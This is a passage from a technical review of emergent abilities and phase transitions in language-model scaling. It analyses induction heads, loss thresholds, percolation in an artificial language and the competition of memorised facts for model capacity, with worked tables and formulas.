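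Between these extremes, performance on a question that depends on a short list of units can accelerate with scale. In the table, each of ten units lowers −ln P by 1, and an irreducible loss of 0.5 remains once the model has learned them all. The model learns two units with every tenfold increase in size. The last column shows a question on which a single unit, learned between 1 and 10 billion parameters, lowers −ln P by 10.

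| Parameters | −ln P, ten units | Pass rate | F | Average local slope since the previous row | Pass rate with one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10.5 | 0.003% | 2.35 | | 0.003% |
| 100 million | 8.5 | 0.02% | 2.14 | 0.09 | 0.003% |
| 1 billion | 6.5 | 0.15% | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.003% |
| 10 billion | 4.5 | 1.1% | 1.50 | 0.16 | 61% |
| 100 billion | 2.5 | 8.2% | 0.92 | 0.26 | 61% |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 61% | −0.69 | 0.70 | 61% |

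The local slope grows almost eightfold, although the model learns units at a constant rate, because each unit removes the same amount from −ln P, and that amount is a growing share of what is left. The theorem that many-step tasks slow down doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each step follows the task scaling law, and here the model learns each unit all at once. After the last unit, F is flat again.

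The quantization model therefore allows acceleration but does not predict it for any particular task. To predict it, researchers would need to know which units the task requires and where they come in the order of learning, and no one has this information for a natural task.

Gradual learning of a single unit can also bend the curve. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, the squared error on a skill is proportional to the number of examples the network still needs. On log-log axes, the local slope therefore rises from 1 when the network has seen half the examples it needs to 9 when it has seen nine-tenths. This slope is for squared error, and their model does not define a pass rate from which to calculate F. In Brill's theory, each unit's loss has a single corner followed by a nearly straight line. If −log P behaved the same way, F would have the shape that Theorem 3 gives for two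 circuits, one of which doesn't improve.

Dates, the clearest case of acceleration, improves across the whole range of models, so it can't depend on just one all-or-nothing unit. Either a short list of units or two competing circuits could explain its curve. Switching off one circuit at a time, as in the test for competing circuits, would help distinguish these explanations. If the task needs all of its units, removing any one should lower the pass rate, by about 63 percent in the example above, whereas removing the weaker of two competing circuits should not.

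## Phase transitions in learned computation

Researchers often call the sudden appearance of a skill a phase transition. Wei and colleagues used the term loosely, for any dramatic change in overall behaviour, and almost every steep curve fits that description. Physicists define the term more narrowly, and few results about neural networks fully meet their definition.

### The physical test

In physics, a phase is a range of conditions over which a system's properties change smoothly, and a phase transition takes the system from one phase to another. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, argue that machine learning should use the word "emergence" in a way closer to this. A claim of a phase transition needs three parts:

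- **A control quantity**, which the experimenter varies, such as temperature.
- **An order parameter**, which measures the structure that forms and changes at a critical value of the control quantity. For boiling water, it can be density.
- **Sharpening.** The more components the system has, the narrower the range over which the order parameter changes.

The order parameter can jump at the critical value, as density does when a liquid boils. It can also rise continuously from zero, which gives the curve a corner but no gap.

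One example of sharpening is a set of points in which random pairs are joined by links. The control quantity is the average number of links per point, and the order parameter is the share of points in the largest connected cluster.

| Average links per point | Largest cluster, 1,000 points | Largest cluster, 1 million points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 | about 10% | about 1% |
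| 1.5 | 58% | 58% |

With infinitely many points, the share would stay at exactly zero up to one link per point and then climb. This is a percolation transition, like the one in Brill's theory of skills.

The task scaling law fails the test. When α is 0.3, the pass rate rises from 10 to 90 percent over a 29,000-fold increase in parameters. A longer answer moves this range towards larger models but doesn't narrow it on a logarithmic axis.

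A plot of scores against model size can't establish a phase transition by itself, because the test is whether the change gets sharper as the system gets larger. If model size is the control quantity, something else has to serve as the size of the system, such as the number of facts to learn. If training time is the control quantity, researchers can run the test by varying model size. Without such a test, a steep curve is only evidence of a fast change.

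### Induction heads

The best-documented abrupt change during training involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" before, an induction head makes "Dursley" more probable the next time "Mrs" appears. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that labels each token with the one before it. The induction head uses these labels to find what came after "Mrs" last time, and copies it.

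In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss, which otherwise fell more and more slowly, briefly fell faster there, making a visible bump in the curve. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

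The models' predictions changed as expected. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two experiments suggest that the induction heads cause the gain. In the first, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could search for a token partly by the token before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had with the original architecture. In the second, they removed individual heads from small attention-only models and found that nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

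The evidence is weaker for large models. The researchers ran no removal experiments on their full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each. They also note that another change, such as learning to combine layers at all, could produce both the induction heads and the rest of the gain. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a small classification task. The loss fell suddenly to near zero as induction heads formed in the second layer, and cutting the first layer's direct path to the output lowered the final accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent.

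Olsson and colleagues tentatively compare the event to melting ice. They have a control quantity (training tokens) and a plausible order parameter (the strength of the induction heads). Although their models differ in size, they do not test whether the window narrows as models grow, so their result is a fast change with a well-supported mechanism.

### Progress beneath a flat loss

A network's parameters can change gradually even when its loss drops suddenly. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues found that networks learning parity problems made steady internal progress while their loss stayed flat.

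The solvable model of Nam and colleagues shows how this can happen. The two parameters whose product gives a skill's strength, a and b, change during training according to:

da/dt ∝ b(S − ab) and db/dt ∝ a(S − ab)

Here S is the skill's full strength. While a and b are small, both change slowly, but their product grows by a constant factor per unit of time. The table shows the growth of a skill that starts at 0.1 percent of full strength, with time given as a share of the time needed to reach 90 percent.

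| Training time | Strength of the skill | Squared error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 1% | 98% |
| 52% | 10% | 81% |
| 76% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 90% | 1% |

In the first quarter of this period, the strength grows tenfold but the error falls by less than 2 percent. A plot of the logarithm of the strength is nearly a straight line through the whole plateau.

A skill that starts weaker has a longer plateau, but its rise from 10 to 90 percent takes the same amount of time. If the skill starts at one millionth of its full strength, the rise takes up 27 percent of the period instead of 48 percent, so the curve looks more sudden when plotted against total training time. But the equations describe one pair of parameters, with no collective change among many components, so this too is a fast change rather than a phase transition under the physical definition.

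### A small transformer that learns to form words

Hong and Hong (2025) make a stronger claim in the title of their November paper, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare to generate text one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 epochs, or passes through the text. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and classified each word as correct if it occurred in the training text and incorrect otherwise.

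Their control quantity is the training epoch, and they track four kinds of order parameter:

- the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the number of correct (or incorrect) words in a 21-word window divided by its mean;
- the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of these counts departs from a Poisson distribution, the pattern of independent random events;
- the number of different correct and incorrect words;
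- the average length of the correct words.

Around epochs 230 to 250, the words the model produced changed noticeably, while the training and validation losses stayed smooth. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The index of dispersion fell below 1 for correct words and rose to about 1 for incorrect ones.

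These measures are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real reorganisation than Hong and Hong take it to be. Every window contains 21 words, so the counts of correct and incorrect words add up to 21. If each word were independently correct with probability q, the count of correct words would have a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), which gives an index (variance divided by mean) of 1 − q. The index for incorrect words would be q. As q rose from 5 to 95 percent, the index for correct words would fall from 0.95 to 0.05 and the index for incorrect words would rise from 0.05 to 0.95. The two indices would therefore swap values even if the only change were that the model spelled more words correctly. The KL divergence is calculated from the same counts. The speed of the change and the longer words are still informative.

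Hong and Hong also interpret the temporary surge of errors as a sign that the network crossed a barrier between two stable states, as in a first-order transition (one with a jump). However, they trained a model of only one size, so their evidence supports a fast change early in training but doesn't show how the change depends on model size. They leave to future work the test for sharpening, which physicists call finite-size scaling, and the question of whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

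### A threshold in the training loss

Training time and model size both affect the loss, so the loss can serve as the control quantity. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. For each task, the scores from all three models fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against training loss.

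Scores improved from the start on eight tasks, but on the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and in Chinese) they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. The threshold does not correspond to a fixed number of parameters. In the longer runs, even the model with 1.5 billion parameters improved on these four tasks once its loss was low enough, whereas in a second experiment, models with up to 6 billion parameters stayed near chance after training on at most 500 billion tokens.

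Du and colleagues scored the two multiple-choice exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which a model gets by giving all four options the same probability. Scoring answers as right or wrong therefore does not explain the flat stretch on these tests.

Other explanations remain possible. Wu and Lo found that opposite trends on easy and hard MMLU questions can keep the average flat, even with a continuous metric. For GSM8K, the main results use exact match, so the flat stretch could come from multiplying many token probabilities. The loss value of 2.2 is specific to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it.

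The data show a threshold followed by a gradual climb, with no sign of the sharpening expected in a physical phase transition. If model size is the size of the system, the transition should be sharper in the model with 32 billion parameters than in the one with 1.5 billion, but the points from models of different sizes follow one curve.

### Percolation in an artificial language

Lubana and colleagues started from a known phase transition and asked whether a network's learning follows it. They invented a language with a simple grammar and rules about which words belong together, such as that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. A small transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words. It saw new sentences at every step, so its progress over time measures the effect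 of more data.

The model learned in stages. After about 100 training steps, its sentences became grammatical. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling and at building sentences. Much later, it began to learn which descriptions suit which entities. Its score on this task eventually reached 30 to 35 percent. The researchers estimate that memorising the pairs in the training data would give at most 20 percent, so the model must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

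To explain the last stage, Lubana and colleagues treat entities and properties as two sets of points and draw a link whenever the training data pairs one with the other. If "man" and "lawyer" share a few properties, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to the other properties of "man". While links are scarce, there are only small, separate clusters, and few such inferences are possible. With E entities and K properties, a large cluster forms when the number of links reaches about

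√(E × K)

One class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs are enough. The theory predicts that if K quadruples, the model will need twice as much training to reach the transition.

The researchers varied K and found this square-root relationship for the rules about descriptions, but not for unscrambling sentences with descriptions. The point at which that skill appeared scaled as K^1.5, so four times the properties took eight times the training. The exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for this.

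The square-root law also predicts only how the transition moves, not the training step at which it happens. Each entity in the language has about 15 percent of its class's properties, which gives roughly 24,000 valid pairs per class. The network would pass the threshold after learning fewer than 2 percent of them. Predicting the step would require knowing how many times a pair must appear in training before it counts as a link.

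Percolation meets the physical test for a phase transition because its transition gets sharper as the graph grows. The evidence that the transformer behaves the same way is incomplete. When Lubana and colleagues added properties, the transition came later, but they describe the shape of the performance curves as extremely consistent, and a sharpening transition would have changed that shape. The match with the square root is good evidence that the structure of the data is linked to the timing of learning, but weaker evidence for a phase transition in the network.

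### Facts that compete for capacity

The result closest to a sudden jump as model size increases comes from an experiment on memorisation. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies of people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and counted how many of the facts a model could complete exactly. The mixing ratio, r, is the biographies' share of the training text.

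With 320,000 biographies and a fixed r, accuracy was near zero for models from 14 million parameters up to a critical size, then rose quickly past 60 percent in larger models. The critical size was larger when r was smaller. Varying r at a fixed model size produced a similar threshold. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters scored near zero up to r = 0.3 and about 80 percent at r = 0.4. The thresholds also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so exact-match scoring can't be their only cause.

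Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At r = 0.2, a model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. At larger ratios, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r, but below r = 0.4 it grew much faster. At r = 0.25, reaching 40 percent accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential fit predicted.

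#### Why a model would ignore facts it has room for

Gu and colleagues compare a fully trained model to someone packing a knapsack. The model can store only M bits of information, and it fills this space with whatever lowers its loss most per bit.

Suppose each fact accounts for a share p of the biography text. Storing one bit about these facts lowers the total loss by rp, and this gain stays the same until the model has stored them all. The loss on web text follows a power law, C + AM^(−α), so each extra bit spent on web text lowers the total loss by

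(1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1)

This gain is large for a small model and shrinks as M grows. A small model does best by spending everything on web text. The facts become worth storing only when the two gains are equal, which happens at a capacity of:

M_c = ((1 − r)Aα / (rp))^(1/(α+1))

Above M_c, all additional capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored all of them. This takes a capacity of M_c + H, where H is the total information in the facts. A model can therefore fail to store any of the facts even though they would easily fit.

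The researchers estimate α at about 0.283 for their web text. At that value, when the mixing ratio r is small, reducing it tenfold makes the critical size about six times larger.

The theory also predicts that throwing away data can help. With fewer biographies at the same mixing ratio, the model sees each one more often, which lowers M_c. A 410-million-parameter model trained on all 1.28 million biographies remembered almost none of them. When Gu and colleagues trained it on a random 56 percent of them, it got about 40 percent of the full set right. With 62.5 percent of the biographies, accuracy was near zero.

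The knapsack argument also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with model size M as M^(−(α+1)), or M^(−1.283). In a test with biographies of different frequencies, the measured exponent was −1.152. This agrees reasonably well with the prediction, but it does not favor the knapsack argument over the quantization model, in which networks learn the most frequent skills first. That model gives the same exponent for the rarest skill a network has learned.

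#### How sharp the transition is

As capacity M grows from M_c to M_c + H, the share of facts that an ideal model stores is (M − M_c)/H. The theory therefore predicts a straight-line rise from 0 to 1, with a sudden change in slope at each end but no jump. If M_c is 100 million bits and H is 10 million, the whole rise takes place within a 10 percent increase in capacity. It would look instantaneous in an experiment that doubles the model size at each step.

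Whether the transition sharpens depends on what counts as the size of the system. With ten times as many facts at the same mixing ratio, the critical size M_c grows about sixfold but H grows tenfold, so the rise becomes wider relative to M_c. The rise becomes narrower if the web text contains more to learn or if the biographies make up a smaller share of the mixture. The theory gives a true critical point for an ideal learner, but adding components does not always make the transition sharper. Gu and colleagues repeated the mixing-ratio experiments on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and also found thresholds. They do not report how the width changes with size, and steps of 0.05 or 0.1 in r would be too coarse to measure a narrow transition.

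They expect the effect to be less visible in ordinary data, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty and so have different thresholds. On PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families could generally answer reliably about less popular topics, with the required popularity falling as a power law in model size. On a test with many topics, these separate thresholds would blend into a gradual rise in accuracy.

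### From training time to model size

A transition during training creates a jump in a scaling curve only if some but not all models in the series reach it. Suppose a model with N parameters goes through the transition after T(N) tokens and trains on D(N) tokens in total. The model has the skill associated with the transition at the end of training if D(N) is at least T(N).

Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads shows that a sharp change during training can be invisible when trained models of different sizes are compared. Their models formed induction heads after about the same number of tokens and had nearly the same amount of in-context learning afterwards. If developers train models of every size on 100 billion tokens, all models with more than one layer will have completed this transition.

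When larger models are trained on more text, as Hu and colleagues' were, the window in which induction heads form can appear as a bend in performance at a certain model size. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to models with 125 to 250 million parameters. The tasks on which they found acceleration also test in-context learning. Their 0.1-billion-parameter model saw about 2 billion tokens, and their 0.2-billion-parameter model saw about 4 billion. If induction heads form at a similar point in those models, the two smallest would have stopped training before the window and the third in the middle of it. The window may fall at a different token count in their models, since the data and batch sizes differ.

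Larger models can also learn a skill earlier, or learn one that smaller models never do. On a test of repeated strings, Baherwani and colleagues found both patterns in Pythia models, which all trained on the same amount of text. A skill can therefore jump as model size grows, even when the amount of training text is fixed. With a fixed amount of text, the loss scaling law similarly turns Du and colleagues' loss threshold into a threshold in model size. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7, α is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. The loss then reaches the threshold of 2.2 at about 3.1 billion parameters. With more training text, a smaller model would reach it.

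The accounts predict different shapes for F, the transformed pass rate:

| Account | Evidence that the change sharpens | F against log N |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Not tested | One drop if only larger models train past the window, otherwise no bend |
| Loss threshold | None: models of different sizes share one curve | Flat at chance, then a corner and a fall |
| Percolation | In the theory, but not shown in the network | Flat, then steep, with a slope that varies |
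| Competition for capacity | Depends on what grows | Flat, then a drop to near-perfect recall over a narrow range |

The study of the Shakespeare model makes no prediction about F, because it neither varies the model size nor measures a pass rate.

For percolation, suppose the number of links is proportional to N and a model answers a question correctly if both of the question's words belong to the largest cluster. In the simple random graph, the pass rate is 3 percent at 1.1 links per point, 34 percent at 1.5, 63 percent at 2 and 88 percent at 3. The average local slope is 3.8 over the first interval, 3.0 over the second and 3.2 over the third. The slope keeps growing after that, because the share of points outside the cluster shrinks exponentially. Hu and colleagues would call this mixed growth, with acceleration at the threshold and again as the pass rate nears 100 percent.

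For a single fact that competes for capacity, F stays at the value for guessing until the model stores the fact, then falls without limit. If guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, F is 1.53 up to that threshold. One such threshold fits Dates poorly, as does a single all-or-nothing skill, because Dates has no flat stretch. Several thresholds at different model sizes could still produce its average. If so, the separate curves for its 20 questions would show the steps.
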